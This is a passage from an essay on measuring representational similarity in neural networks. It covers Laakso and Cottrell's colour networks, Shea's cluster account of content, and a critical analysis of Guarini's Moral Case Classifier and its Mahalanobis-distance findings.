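2. In each network, compute the Euclidean distance between every pair of vectors. With m inputs there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs.
3. Compute the correlation between the two lists of distances.

Suppose four colour samples, A to D, produce these activation vectors in three networks, the second of which has an extra hidden unit:

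| Sample | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| B | (0.4, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.5, 0.7) | (0.7, 0.1) |
| C | (0.4, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.5, 0.7) | (0.7, 0.35) |
| D | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.5, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.35) |

The four points form a rectangle in each network, so the six distances come in equal pairs:

| Pairs | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
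|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B–C and A–D | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| A–C and B–D | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

Every distance in network 2 is double the corresponding distance in network 1, so the correlation is 1, although no activation vector in one network resembles its counterpart in the other. For networks 1 and 3, subtracting the mean from each list of distances leaves −0.1, 0 and 0.1 for network 1, and 0.1, −0.25 and 0.15 for network 3, with each value occurring twice. The products of the paired values add up to 0.01, and the sums of squares are 0.04 and 0.19. Dividing 0.01 by the square root of 0.04 × 0.19 gives a correlation of 0.11. Sample A's nearest neighbour is B in network 1 but D in network 3.

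Shifting, rotating or reflecting all the points together leaves the distances between them unchanged, so it does not affect the correlation. Multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not affect it either. Adding a constant to every distance also leaves the correlation unchanged, which is a drawback. For example, distances of 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly with distances of 11, 12 and 13, even though the points in the second case are almost equally far apart.

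Stretching one axis more than another does change the result. Network 3 is network 1 with differences along the first axis doubled and differences along the second multiplied by 0.625. As with the rescaled units earlier, a readout can compensate through its weights and constant, so networks 1 and 3 could classify every input identically and still get a score of 0.11 when compared.

Mahalanobis distance removes the difference. Take the distance between two activation vectors x and y, using the covariance matrix S of all the activation vectors. If an invertible matrix M transforms every vector, the covariance matrix becomes MSMᵀ, and the squared distance becomes

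(Mx − My)ᵀ (MSMᵀ)⁻¹ (Mx − My) = (x − y)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − y)

because each M cancels against an inverse. In all three networks, neighbouring corners of the rectangle now lie 2 standard deviations apart and opposite corners 2.83. (For network 2 we leave out the middle unit, which never varies and would deprive the covariance matrix of its inverse.) Every correlation is 1.

Neither measure is right for every purpose. A linear readout can undo any invertible linear transformation, so Mahalanobis distance suits comparing what such a readout could extract from two hidden layers. But it also removes the difference in emphasis between networks 1 and 3, where A's nearest neighbour changed. That difference matters for Churchland's theory, because the theory is about what lies close together. When there is only one more point than there are units, as in the earlier case of 25 points in 24 dimensions, Mahalanobis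 distance makes all the points equally far apart.

Neuroscientists use an intermediate version in representational similarity analysis, which compares brains and networks in much the same way. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes measuring distances after a transformation that makes the noise equal in all directions. The covariance matrix comes from variation across repeated responses to the same stimulus, and the differences between stimuli keep their relative sizes when measured against that noise. An ordinary trained classifier gives the same activations each time it receives the same input, so it has no such noise to measure. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the literature as "hopelessly replete" with similarity measures and says researchers have not settled what it means for two systems to be alike.

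### 627 samples and five names

Laakso and Cottrell tried their measure on networks that name colours. They took spectrophotometer readings, which record how strong the light from a sample is at each wavelength, for 627 samples, and kept 12 readings per sample. A network had to call each sample red, yellow, green, blue or purple, with one output unit per name. The samples reached the networks in four encodings, which Laakso and Cottrell liken to the senses of different species:

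- The real encoding gave the 12 readings as numbers between 0 and 1.
- The binary encoding wrote each reading as an eight-digit binary number, which makes 96 inputs.
- The Gaussian encoding spread each reading over five units, with the most activation in the units closest to its value.
- The sequential encoding gave only the sample's position in the list, from 001 to 627, with one unit per digit.

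The last of these contains no information about light. But the list was in order of colour, with 115 reds followed by 120 yellows and so on, so a network could still learn the names from it. The code scrambles the order somewhat, because samples 245 and 345 differ by 0.1 on one unit, just as samples 244 and 245 do.

For each encoding, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks with three hidden units, each starting from different random weights. They trained on 523 samples and used the other 104 to decide when to stop. Then they ran all 627 samples through every network, measured the distance between the hidden-layer activations for each pair of samples, and correlated the networks' lists of 196,251 distances.

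The arrangements in networks with the same encoding had correlations above 0.87. Correlations across the binary, real and Gaussian encodings were all above 0.8, and those between these networks and the sequential ones were somewhat lower. Some of this agreement could come from similarity between the encodings themselves, which Laakso and Cottrell also measured. The real and Gaussian encodings had a correlation of nearly 1 before any training, so the agreement between those networks is unsurprising. The binary encoding correlated with both at only about 0.6, and the sequential encoding had almost no correlation with the rest, so training brought the arrangements in the binary and sequential networks closer to those in the others.

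A second experiment varied the size of the hidden layer from one unit to ten. It used the real encoding, now with all 61 of the original readings, and a variant of the sequential one. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. The larger networks agreed closely across sizes as long as they shared an encoding, with an average correlation of 0.934 for both encodings. Distances in the hidden layers correlated with the input distances at only 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one, so the hidden layers were not copies of the input. Ten more networks per encoding, all with five hidden units and different starting weights, gave average correlations between networks of 0.929 and 0.944.

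Networks trained on the real encoding correlated only weakly, at about 0.3, with networks trained on the sequential one. Laakso and Cottrell plausibly attribute this to shorter training, but the first experiment remains the main evidence for their claim about different "species". Their claim about different numbers of hidden units is much better supported.

A high correlation can also come from the labels alone. Training pushes samples with the same name together and samples with different names apart. Imagine two networks that have each collapsed the five colours into five points. If the colours are equally common, about a fifth of all pairs share a name and have a distance of 0. Let the remaining distances average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and let there be no correlation at all between the two networks in which colours lie near which. The correlation over all pairs is then

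0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2²) = 0.83

Two networks can have a figure above 0.8 even if they classify the same samples as red but one places red closer to purple and the other places it closer to green. The figures of 0.93 are harder to get this way, though still possible if the distances are less spread out.

### Faces, where the arrangement can differ

Churchland describes each category by its prototype, the average of its activation vectors, and holds that the distances between prototypes reflect how similar the categories are. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, therefore compared prototypes separately. He first repeated Laakso and Cottrell's colour experiments and got similar results. He then trained networks to recognise people from photographs, using the CAFE set (8 images each of 10 people) and the Yale set (11 images each of 15 people).

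For each set he trained 20 networks with 80 hidden units and 105 smaller ones with 5 to 25. All of them reached 91% to 99% accuracy on held-out images. For every pair of comparable networks he computed three correlations: one over all images, as Laakso and Cottrell had done, one over the prototypes, and one over the images of each person, averaged across people.

| Photographs and hidden units | All images | Prototypes | Images of one person |
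|---|---|---|---|
| CAFE, 80 units | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Yale, 80 units | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| CAFE, 5 to 25 units | 0.83 | 0.07 | below 0.1 |
| Yale, 5 to 25 units | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The smaller networks are similar on the original measure, but they arrange the people in almost unrelated ways. The labels can account for this. In the CAFE set, 280 of the 3,160 pairs of images show the same person. If the distances within those pairs are close to zero and the other distances vary by about 14% around their mean, a correlation of 0.07 between prototypes is enough to produce an overall correlation of 0.83.

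It is less clear why the larger networks agree. A wide hidden layer with random starting weights may roughly preserve the distances among the input images, and training may leave much of that arrangement in place. The agreement would then come from the photographs, not from anything the networks had learned about faces. Running the same comparison on untrained networks would help test this explanation.

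The colour networks arranged cases more consistently than the networks that named people. Townsend trained a broad range of networks on several colour tasks and found consistent arrangements, which also matched the structure of human colour judgements. It probably matters that colours shade into one another. A sample on the border of blue and green favours placing those two clusters side by side, whereas naming ten people doesn't require any person's cluster to lie near any other's.

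### Clusters as the carriers of content

If networks can form the same groups but arrange them differently, it matters whether the groups or their arrangement determines what a network represents. The philosopher Nicholas Shea had already argued for the groups in his thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), which holds that the items in a hidden layer that carry content are clusters of activation vectors. The journal version is *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007).

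Shea argues against the assumption that each hidden unit represents a property and that a pattern of activation represents a combination of these properties. He points out that, on this assumption, adding a single unit changes the content of every pattern. Even an untrained network with random weights would have contents, since some odd assortment of inputs always activates a given unit. Clusters of activation patterns appear only with training. To find them, Shea plots the activation vectors of the training inputs that the network classifies correctly and groups the points that lie close together. A cluster represents whatever task-relevant property its inputs share with each other but not with those in the other clusters. The network need not have been trained to report that property. For example, NETtalk's clusters separate vowels from consonants, although its outputs were individual sounds.

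The main argument for this account is that it explains how networks handle new inputs. A new input produces an activation vector that no training input produced. If the vector falls into an existing cluster because the input has the property shared by the training inputs there, that explains why the network answers correctly. The account also allows for error. If the vector falls into a cluster but the input lacks the property, the network misrepresents the input, and its output will usually be wrong too.

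Shea's justification for grouping by distance is that nearby points are similar inputs to the next layer, whatever its weights. That is correct, but distant points can also produce the same output. In the earlier four-point example, (5, 5) and (1, 1) were far apart but got the same score, so a cluster analysis could separate points that the readout does not distinguish. To allow for something like this, Shea suggests refining the clusters by checking how much a small step from each point changes the next layer's response, though he offers this as an untested idea.

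Shea is more guarded about principal components. He says that some clusters might be combinations of others, and that principal component analysis could then find the basic ones, with each component as a basic carrier of content. But many other sets of directions describe the same points with the same number of dimensions, so Shea wants most components to correspond to regions that a cluster actually occupies. This condition is demanding because clusters need not lie at right angles as components do, and a component often runs between two clusters, as it did from A to B earlier. The networks in Laakso and Cottrell's first experiment had three hidden units and so at most three components, too few for each of the five colour clusters to have its own.

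On Shea's account, two networks can share content and still score badly on Laakso and Cottrell's test, because their clusters could have the same contents but be in different places. He regards a high score as sufficient for shared content, at least for networks that form clusters and learned the same task from the same samples. The calculation for five colours shows that only a score near 1 guarantees the same arrangement, but the networks in that calculation have the same clusters with the same members, which is all Shea needs. Townsend's small face networks are also consistent with Shea's account, provided each person's images form a cluster. They are a problem for Churchland, who by 1998 had stopped appealing to axes and held that a point gets its content partly from its position relative to other points.

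### Does shared geometry amount to shared meaning?

Churchland thought Laakso and Cottrell's results decisively answered the objection about shared spaces. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) replied that the results answer a different question. Laakso and Cottrell had shown how to compare activation patterns between hidden layers with different numbers of units, where each axis is a unit. The original objection concerned axes that stand for properties. Suppose one person's idea of Nebraska includes its distance from Guadalajara, and another person has never heard of Guadalajara. Fodor and Lepore want to know how similar the two ideas are, which can't be learned by counting neurons.

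Critics are right that distances alone cannot settle what a network represents. A network for musical notes could have its points in the same arrangement as a network for colours. Laakso and Cottrell's comparison is possible only because the experimenter knows which sample produced which point. Churchland's revised theory also requires causal relations between the points and features of the world, so the geometry only partly determines what the points represent. Shea replies that the critics' objection still assumes each unit represents one property. If clusters carry the content instead, a layer with three units and a layer with ten can represent the same things.

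Fodor and Lepore add that the function of a brain state depends on its connections. A pattern that triggers flight in a small brain may do nothing when the same neurons are part of a larger one. Likewise, the function of a hidden-layer pattern depends on the readout. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that similarity scores can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism in both brains and deep networks.

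The Nebraska case is an example of a wider problem, that of collateral information. Two people know different things about their grandmothers, such as their names, ages and characters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains that if everything a person knows affects where a concept lies, the measured similarity between two people's concepts of a grandmother will be low. Calvo Garzón (2003), in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, argues that Laakso and Cottrell's simulations cannot help Churchland here. Laakso and Cottrell trained all their networks on the same colour samples, so they did not test what happens when experience differs. Shea replies that a different arrangement does not imply different content, because a cluster's content is the property it tracks. This protects his own theory but gives up the idea that the distances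 between concepts are part of their meaning.

There is also an old doubt about whether distance can model similarity. The distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x, but the psychologist Amos Tversky found in the 1970s that people rate North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. Laakso and Cottrell cite Tversky's work in their later chapter *Churchland on Connectionism* (2006), along with Carol Krumhansl's argument that similarity depends on how crowded the surrounding space is. *Connectionism and Psychological Notions of Similarity* responds to the symmetry objection for networks in general. It treats similarity as a by-product of categorising and describes how networks produce asymmetric effects as they categorise.

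Mahalanobis distance is not always symmetrical either. It is symmetrical with a pooled covariance, but when each cluster has its own covariance, the distance depends on which cluster's covariance is used. In the earlier example, the means of the wide cluster A and the narrow cluster B are 2.5 standard deviations apart when measured by A's spread and 10 when measured by B's.

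## A network that classifies moral cases: its components and distances

People sometimes find two cases similar even though they judge them differently. Judith Thomson used this in a 1971 essay on abortion. She asks the reader to imagine waking up after a kidnapping, connected to a famous violinist who needs the reader's kidneys to filter his blood. Anyone who disconnects lets the violinist die. Thomson compares this with a pregnancy resulting from rape, and argues that if disconnecting is permissible, then so is abortion in that case. Some people who had judged the two cases differently change their minds when they hear the comparison.

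Guarini wanted to explain how such people can see a similarity that their own verdicts contradict. His paper *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (Topoi, 2013) applies Churchland's idea that similarity is closeness in activation space to a small network, the Moral Case Classifier. The network classifies one killing as impermissible, yet the case is closer to the permissible cases by Mahalanobis distance. Guarini uses this mismatch to draw conclusions about how killing and other features contribute to the network's verdicts.

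### Training on unfinished cases

The Moral Case Classifier is a simple recurrent network, like Elman's, with 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 24 context units that hold copies of the hidden activations, and 1 output unit. Guarini could not get it to train reliably with fewer than 24 hidden units. The network reads a case one phrase at a time. Each case names an agent, an action (killing or allowing to die) and a second person, and the people are Jack and Jill. Most cases add one or more motives or consequences, drawn from six motives and eight consequences. The target output is 1 for permissible cases, such as a killing in self-defence that saves many innocent lives, and −1 for impermissible ones, such as "Jill kills Jack to make money".

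Each phrase enters the network as its own list of eight numbers. There are 18 phrases and only eight input units, so the phrases have to share units, whereas Elman gave every word its own unit. The sharing affects one of Guarini's checks, described below.

Guarini compared two ways of training the network. In straight training, the target is 0 after every phrase until the case is complete, when it becomes 1 or −1. In subcase training, the network classifies the case as it comes in. A killing in self-defence that also makes many innocent people suffer might have a target of 1 after the motive and −1 after the consequence. Guarini never trained the network directly on bare cases such as "Jack kills Jill", so the verdicts presumably began with the first motive or consequence.

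Subcase training worked far better than straight training. It was faster whenever both methods succeeded, and it sometimes succeeded where straight training failed. This is probably because straight training sets a target of 0 after every early phrase, which doesn't train the hidden layer to distinguish those phrases, although the final verdict depends on them. For details of the method, Guarini refers readers to earlier work, including *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010).

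The 2013 simulations used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing. If every context unit connects to every hidden unit, as is usual in such networks, the network has 792 weights, not counting constants. Many different settings of these weights could fit the 59 training cases.

### Fourteen components drawn as cones

Guarini computed the principal components of the activation vectors for all 326 cases. To show more than three components at once, he drew each case as a cone in three-dimensional space. The centre of the base shows the scores on the first three components, the width of the base shows the fourth and the height of the cone shows the fifth. The position of the tip shows the next three. The colours of the shell and the base, each mixed from red, green and blue, show the last six. He chose 14 dimensions because early versions of the network had 14 possible phrases. Cones can hide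 one another, so users can rotate the space, zoom in and delete cones. Guarini also rescaled the dimensions to keep the cones legible, so the plot does not show how much the cases vary along each component. The main text does not give percentages of explained variance.

Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, reports that the first component separates the two verdicts for the same 326 cases, with every impermissible case to the right of zero and every permissible case to the left. Within each group, cases generally lie further right the more they involve killing, revenge or the suffering of many innocents, and further left the more they involve self-defence, freedom from an imposed burden or the relief of extreme suffering.

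Some of this is expected, because the components were computed from all the cases, so the variance they describe includes the separation between the verdicts. But the verdict need not be the largest component. In the two-spirals network of Shultz and colleagues, the largest component of the contributions followed a coordinate rather than the answer. The ordering within each group is more informative, because a network could map all the cases with the same verdict to a single point.

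Guarini describes the fifth component, shown as the height of the cones, only for the permissible cases. Cones are tall for cases that involve freedom from an imposed burden or the saving of many innocent lives, and taller for cases that involve both. The same is true of self-defence and the relief of extreme suffering. Only cases that combine self-defence with relief of suffering have cones as tall as those that combine freedom from a burden with many lives saved. So this component seems to add up several considerations in favour of an act. Guarini does not report whether the pattern holds among impermissible cases, or whether the output weights let the fifth component influence the verdict. He labelled the components by looking at plots, as Elman did.

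According to Guarini, the network produces this similarity space "for free", because the training didn't specify which cases resemble each other. But the training did supply the verdicts, which already group the cases by features such as killing and self-defence.

### A killing that lies nearer the permissible cases

In violinist-type cases, someone allows another person to die and is freed from an imposed burden. Guarini trained the network to classify these cases as permissible and killing for the same result as impermissible. Someone who accepts disconnecting the violinist but rejects abortion after rape would give these verdicts.

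He then singled out one of the killings. The companion chapter gives the wording of what appears to be the same case and calls it C. In C, Jill kills Jack "to obtain freedom from imposed burden", which frees her from being bedridden for nine months and from an invasion of privacy. Guarini means C to represent the abortion of a very difficult pregnancy resulting from rape. The network classifies C as impermissible, and C falls on the impermissible side of the first component. But when Guarini measured its Mahalanobis distance from the mean of each group, he found it closer to the permissible cases.

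The Topoi paper's main text gives neither distance. The chapter plots each group separately by distance from its own mean, and its captions place C "near 6" in the permissible plot and at the far right of the impermissible one. The chapter's text mixes up which plot contains a case from the other group, but the captions fit the argument. If the permissible cases form a Gaussian cluster in all 24 dimensions, a typical member lies 4.9 from the mean, and between 5% and 6% of members lie farther out than 6. C's distance is therefore plausible for an outlying permissible case. C is at the far right of the other plot, so few impermissible cases, if any, lie farther from the impermissible mean.

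### Guarini's explanation and his checks

Guarini attributes the mismatch to a difference between the weights leading into the hidden layer, which fix a case's position, and the output weights. On his account, killing counts towards impermissibility and freedom from a burden counts towards permissibility throughout the network. In the hidden layer, freedom outweighs killing, which puts the case near the permissible ones. The output weights change how much each feature counts but not which way, so killing outweighs freedom in the verdict. Each feature follows what moral philosophers call a contributory standard, a rule that sets which way a feature counts without settling the verdict alone.

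Guarini supports the directions with two tests. He presented bare killings, such as "Jack kills Jill", and the network classified them as impermissible. He also replaced the verb with a list of numbers that the network had never met, which gave roughly "Jill [blank] Jack and freedom from imposed burden results", and the output was permissible. (His list of possible explanations describes the original case as coming out permissible. This must be a slip, because the network classified it as impermissible.)

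The blank test lacks a control, because Guarini does not report the output for the blank verb without any consequence. If that output was also permissible, the phrase about freedom may have changed nothing. The blank may also not be neutral. If the 18 known phrases span all eight dimensions of the input, the blank's list of numbers is a weighted sum of theirs, and it affects each hidden unit's total exactly as that sum would. The blank could therefore act partly like "allows to die" or like one of the motives. The test with bare killings needs a similar control, the output for a bare case of allowing to die. If the network classified that case as impermissible too, its output for bare killings would be weak evidence of how it treats killing in particular.

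Guarini also considers whether an imbalance in the number of cases could explain the mismatch. Four training cases and 33 test cases combined killing with freedom from an imposed burden, and all came out impermissible. Another 4 training cases and 33 test cases combined allowing to die with the same freedom, and all came out permissible. Freedom from a burden therefore occurs equally often with either verdict, so Guarini concludes that the number of cases does not explain the mismatch.

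According to the companion chapter, C lies where it does partly because the network trained on many cases with C's other features, including the absence of two consequences (being bedridden and an invasion of privacy), and many of those cases were permissible. The balanced counts in the Topoi paper do not cover these two consequences, which matters because Mahalanobis distance is very sensitive to how often a feature occurs in a group.

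### The same mismatch without any change in the weighing

The analysis from here on is ours, not Guarini's. We begin with an artificial example in which the hidden layer weighs each feature exactly as the readout does. A case's position is a single number, and the readout classifies the case as impermissible if that number is positive. Killing adds 4, freedom from a burden subtracts 3, and allowing to die and an unknown verb each add 0.

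| Case | Position | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Killing alone | 4 | Impermissible |
| Unknown verb, freedom from a burden | −3 | Permissible |
| Allowing to die, freedom from a burden | −3 | Permissible |
| Killing, freedom from a burden | 1 | Impermissible |

The verdicts match all those that Guarini reports for such cases. Suppose that all the impermissible cases together have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, while the permissible cases have a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2.5. The killing that brings freedom, at 1, is 3 standard deviations from the impermissible mean and 2 from the permissible mean. So by Mahalanobis distance it is closer to the permissible cases, as C is, even though killing outweighs freedom in both the hidden layer and the verdict. The mismatch arises entirely because the permissible cases are more spread out, as in the earlier example of a wide cluster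 and a narrow one.

A second example shows how Guarini's account can still be right. Suppose there are two hidden units. Killing shifts a case's activations by (3, 1), and freedom shifts them by (−2, −3). A readout with weights 1 and 0 gives killing 3 and freedom −2, for a total of 1, so the case is classified as impermissible. Under a pooled covariance, comparing the distances to the two means also amounts to taking a weighted sum of activations. If its weights are 1 and 1, killing gets 4 and freedom −5, for a total of −1, so the case is nearer the mean of the permissible cases. Killing still counts toward impermissible and freedom toward permissible, and only the amounts change, as Guarini says.

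Even here, the hidden layer does not contain a separate classification that the readout then reverses. The weights of 1 and 1 come from the researcher's choice of distance, and no unit in the network computes that comparison. Along the first principal component, C already lies on the impermissible side before the output weights are applied. If each group has its own covariance, the comparison is not a weighted sum. How much a feature moves a case towards one group then depends on the rest of the case, so killing has no single contribution "at the level of the hidden units".

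### Which covariance, and how wide a cluster

Guarini writes that Mahalanobis distance uses "the covariance matrices of the data points in question", and the chapter has a separate plot for each group, with distances measured from that group's own mean. Both suggest that each group had its own covariance matrix, though neither text states this. Using a pooled covariance matrix instead would reverse the result in the one-dimensional example. If the groups are the same size, the pooled standard deviation is 1.90, and the killing lies 1.58 standard deviations from the impermissible mean and 2.63 from the permissible one.

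Measuring the Mahalanobis distance to each group with that group's own covariance favours the wider group. *Classification Using Global and Local Mahalanobis Distances* (Ghosh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) includes a test problem with two Gaussian classes that share a centre, one with five times the variance of the other in every direction. Every point except the centre is nearer the wide class by this distance, including points in the middle that are much more likely to come from the narrow class.

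In 24 dimensions, small differences in spread add up. If the permissible cluster is only 10% wider than the impermissible one in every direction, and both are Gaussian and equally common, their covariance determinants differ enough to affect classification. A case is more likely to be permissible only if its squared distance to the permissible mean is smaller than its squared distance to the impermissible mean by more than 48 × ln 1.1, or about 4.6. Since C is at distance 6 from the permissible mean, it would have to be more than 6.37 from the impermissible mean. The caption puts C at the far right, which suggests that the distance may well be larger than that, but we would need the actual distance and the two determinants to tell which cluster is more likely.

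Guarini defends Mahalanobis distance by arguing that it does not assume a normal distribution. The formula works for any set of points, but whether the nearer group is also the more similar one depends on the shapes of the groups. These shapes differ between trained networks. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) compares the variance of each class with the overall variance in several image classifiers. The class variances deviate much more from the overall variance in SwinV2 and DeiT3 than in ViT-augreg, whose activations also look more Gaussian. The shapes of the Moral Case Classifier's groups therefore need to be measured.

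Ghosh and colleagues propose computing each point's distance from every class and fitting a flexible model that predicts the class from all those distances, instead of simply choosing the nearest class. One could fit such a model to the 326 moral cases, leaving C out, and then use it to predict a verdict from C's two distances. If it predicts "impermissible", C's distances are normal for an impermissible case and there is no mismatch to explain.

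### Rare phrases and mixed groups

The way the moral cases are built provides another explanation. Each case either contains a phrase or does not. Suppose that a phrase shifts the activation vector by an amount a along an axis of its own, and that a proportion p of a group's cases contain it. The group's mean on that axis is pa and its variance is p(1 − p)a². A case with the phrase lies (1 − p)a from the mean, so the phrase adds

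(1 − p)²a² / (p(1 − p)a²) = (1 − p)/p

to the squared Mahalanobis distance. The amount a cancels. Under these assumptions, the distance depends on how rare the phrase is in the group and not on how strongly the network responds to it, let alone on whether the phrase affects the verdict.

If freedom from being bedridden occurs in 30% of permissible cases and 10% of impermissible ones, it adds 2.3 to C's squared distance from the permissible mean and 9 to that from the impermissible mean. If freedom from an invasion of privacy is equally common, the two phrases together add 4.7 and 18. With a pooled covariance and equally large groups, the figures for one phrase are 3.3 and 5.4, a smaller gap. This example gives each phrase its own axis, which a real hidden layer will not do, but it shows how C could end up far from the impermissible cases because few of them mention nine months in bed. Guarini's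 balanced counts rule out this explanation for freedom from an imposed burden, provided that the groups are of similar size. He could rule it out for the other two phrases by publishing the same counts for them.

Directions unrelated to the verdict can distort the distance in other ways too. A readout with one output responds to a single direction out of 24, while Mahalanobis distance uses all 24. For example, the hidden layer may still encode whether Jack or Jill is the agent, which should make no moral difference. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) simulates a similar problem, with one dimension that distinguishes the classes and many that do not. Its remedy is to take a point's squared distance to each class and subtract its squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the data. This helps to recognise unfamiliar inputs, but it does not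 change which of two groups is nearer, because it subtracts the same amount from both distances.

Both of Guarini's groups probably consist of subgroups. The permissible cases include both letting someone die to escape a burden and killing in self-defence. As in the earlier example of two tight groups, their mean may lie where there are no cases, and their wide spread makes points outside the group seem close to it. The impermissible group mixes killings for money or revenge with the 37 killings that bring freedom from a burden. C could be close to the other 36 and still be far from the whole group's mean. Ghosh and colleagues develop a local version of the distance for such classes, which gives more weight to nearby points. For the moral cases, listing C's nearest neighbours would be a good start. If most of them are other killings that bring freedom from a burden, C belongs to a compact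 subgroup of impermissible cases. If they are the corresponding cases of allowing someone to die, Guarini's description of C as similar to the permissible cases is much more convincing.

Guarini highlights only one of the 37 killings, although his explanation concerns killing to escape a burden in general. The two distances for all 37 would show whether C is typical. If only the cases that mention bed rest or privacy lie nearer the permissible group, the cause is probably those phrases rather than the weighing of killing against freedom.

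### Too few cases for the covariance

Guarini does not say how many cases each group contains or whether he used the test cases to estimate the 300 entries of the covariance matrix. For n Gaussian points in 24 dimensions, errors in the estimated covariance multiply the squared distance of a new point by (n − 1)/(n − 26) on average. If he used all the cases and they split evenly, each group has 163 and the factor is 1.18. If he used only the training cases, about 30 per group, the factor is 7.25 and the individual distances would be close to meaningless.

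Unequal group sizes bias the comparison. With 100 permissible and 226 impermissible cases, the factors are 1.34 and 1.13, so a new point whose true distance from both means is the same would appear about 9% farther from the permissible mean. This bias would work against Guarini's finding, but would favour it if the permissible group were the larger one. Cases that differ only in swapping Jack and Jill may also have nearly the same activation vectors, which would make the effective number of cases smaller than the actual count.

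The distances also depend on whether the estimates included C. The chapter's plot of permissible cases includes C as an extra. If the program computed the mean and covariance from every case in the plot, C pulled both towards itself. With 150 permissible cases, this would reduce a true distance of 6.9 to 6. C presumably also counted among the impermissible cases, which would have reduced its distance from them. A fair comparison would leave C out of both groups, and preferably all the other killings of its kind too.

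### Measurements that would decide

The most direct test of Guarini's explanation uses the output weights, which are not part of the distance calculation. It compares C, a version of C with "allows to die" in place of "kills", and both of these without the phrases about freedom. For two cases that differ in one feature, the difference between their activation vectors shows how far that feature moves the case, and multiplying this difference by the output weights gives the feature's contribution to the score. The same pairs show how much each feature changes the two Mahalanobis distances. If Guarini is right, killing moves the case towards impermissibility on both measures, freedom moves it towards permissibility on both, and only the relative size of the two effects differs between the measures. If the effect of freedom depends heavily on whether the case involves killing, neither feature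 makes a fixed contribution.

One could also split C's squared distance from the impermissible mean into 24 terms, one for each of that group's own principal components. Components at right angles to the output weights cannot affect the score. If they account for most of the distance, C is unusual for an impermissible case in ways that do not affect the verdict.

The order of the phrases also needs checking, because a recurrent network can produce different activations when it receives the same consequences in a different order. *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence* (Guarini and Benko, 2016) compares two networks for moral cases. The one subject to order effects had advantages in learning and in tolerating noise. If swapping C's last two phrases moves it to the other group, the mismatch depends on the order of the phrases as well as their content.

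Finally, the 2013 papers do not report whether the result recurs when the network is retrained from different starting weights. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that recurrent networks can solve the same task with qualitatively different internal dynamics, depending on where training starts. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) similarly found that, in networks that switch between rhythms, one population of units remained largely independent across runs while other parts of the solution varied. Only repeated training could show which parts were consistent. In the Moral Case Classifier, the split along the first component is likely to recur because the task requires it. The task constrains the position of one case relative to two group means much less.

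Retraining a network of this size a hundred times would be quick on a current computer, but anyone other than Guarini would need the 326 cases, the lists of numbers representing the phrases, and the training settings. Papers in this field often omit such details. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, surveyed 49 papers on systems for moral decisions, including an earlier network by Guarini, and found that most lacked a full specification and published code.

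## What the moral classifier's geometry says about reasons

Guarini built the Moral Case Classifier to address a dispute about whether moral judgement needs principles. Generalists, such as utilitarians and Kantians, hold that it does, while particularists doubt it. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, argues that people can judge well case by case without principles, and he has suggested that neural networks could show how they learn to do this. But Guarini thinks the arrangement of cases in his network's hidden layer is easiest to understand if each feature always counts in the same direction, which is a modest kind of principle.

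### Total standards, contributory standards and holism

A total standard settles the verdict whenever it applies. If "killing is wrong" is a total standard and Jack killed Jill, then Jack acted wrongly, whatever the other facts. As a contributory standard, the same sentence means only that killing counts against an act. If Jill kills Jack in self-defence, the self-defence counts in favour of the act and may outweigh the killing. W. D. Ross gave the classic theory of this kind in 1930, with a list of duties, such as keeping promises and being just, that always carry some weight. Guarini defends a weak version, in which the amount a feature contributes varies but the direction does not. He distinguishes it from a strong version, in which the amount is also fixed.

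Dancy rejects both. He is a holist about reasons, holding that a feature that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, gives an example about belief. Something's looking red is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that swaps the look of red and blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. The usual reason now supports the opposite belief, rather than being outweighed by other reasons. Dancy sees no cause to think that moral reasons work differently.

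Critics replied that if features follow no pattern, nobody could learn right from wrong by studying examples. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, Dancy (1999) denies that learning from examples requires the kind of similarity that only a generalist can accept. He also points to neural networks, which follow rules for computing activations and adjusting weights, though none of these is a moral rule. In *Rules*, Churchland similarly looks to computational neuroscience for an account of how people store and apply moral knowledge.

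A trained network is a finite formula that gives a verdict for every input, so one can write down whatever it has learned. That alone does not prove the generalists right. *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) reports that both sides agree a moral principle must do more than correctly link facts to verdicts. It must also explain the verdicts and leave out irrelevant detail, and a list of 792 weights does neither. The dispute is therefore about whether something shorter, stated in moral terms, describes what the network does.

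### The argument against indivisible wholes

Guarini first argues against a view he calls ultra holism. On this view, killing to obtain freedom from a burden contributes to the verdict as a single unit, and neither the killing nor the freedom makes a contribution of its own. Guarini admits that testing the features separately cannot rule this out, because they might each contribute when apart but merge when they occur together.

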